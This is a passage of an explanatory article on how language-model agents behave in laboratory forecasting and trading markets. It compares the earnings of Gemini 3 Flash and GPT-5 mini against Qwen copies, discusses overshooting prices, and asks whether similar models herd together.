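Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini 3 Flash or one GPT-5 mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B. The two models had looked equally sophisticated among their own copies, where both priced at or near 60. Both began the same way against Qwen, then switched to following the trend. Gemini earned 535.5 points a period, compared with 387.9 for its Qwen opponents, but GPT-5 mini earned 320.1 while its Qwen opponents earned 405.8. Gemini's explanations show it predicting the other agents' forecasts, whereas GPT-5 mini at first blended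 the trend with the fundamental value.

Each agent's pay depended only on the accuracy of its own forecasts, so Gemini didn't take its earnings from the other agents, although the paper describes it as exploiting them. Gemini also sometimes cited the price formula, which wasn't in its prompt. It probably remembered the formula from the published experiment.

Actual trading is a better test because one trader can profit from another's mistake. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran three markets in which six models from 2024 or earlier traded shares with one another. Average final portfolio values ranged from 668.5 to 689.6, a gap of about 3%. GPT-3.5 finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had seemed to reason more deeply in Kim's experiment. Prices stayed near the shares' fundamental value in two of the three markets, so there was little mispricing to exploit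 in those markets.

### Do overshooting agents misjudge people?

For customers and traders, this is only an inference. None of these market experiments put models and people in the same market.

In the forecasting market, a player earns nothing when a forecast misses by 7 or more, so an agent that kept forecasting 60 while people drove the price into the hundreds, as in the human bubbles, would earn nothing until the bubble ended. But Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini both stopped forecasting 60 after seeing prices move away from it. With frequent feedback, overshoot may reduce a model's earnings only in the first few rounds. Overshoot is a more plausible worry for a sealed bid or a product's launch price, where the model has no such chance to correct the error.

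How much an agent loses by trusting the equilibrium also depends on the payoff rule. In the market of Henning and colleagues, each share was worth 14 at the end, and people's average price typically differed from that by about 21. An agent that sold to them at 20 because it thought the shares were worth 14 would miss the peak but still get 6 more than each share was worth. In a beauty contest, an agent that trusts the equilibrium usually loses.

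### Do similar models move together?

Laboratory markets provide direct evidence that language-model traders behave alike. Of the 15 models that Saxena and colleagues tested, 14 produced a bubble either in every run or in none. Henning and colleagues found that models' trading strategies varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that models act on their stated forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Agents that share a forecast are therefore likely to place similar orders.

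The claim is still an inference for real markets. Copies of a model in an experiment share their instructions and see the same price history, while competing firms would give their agents different data, tools and goals. Those differences could matter a lot, because Ouyang and Sui made bubbles larger or smaller by changing only the prompt.

Moving together is sometimes harmless. Six copies of Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at exactly 60. Saxena and colleagues also replaced the copies with six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. About half of those 50 runs ended in a bubble, some after a long calm.
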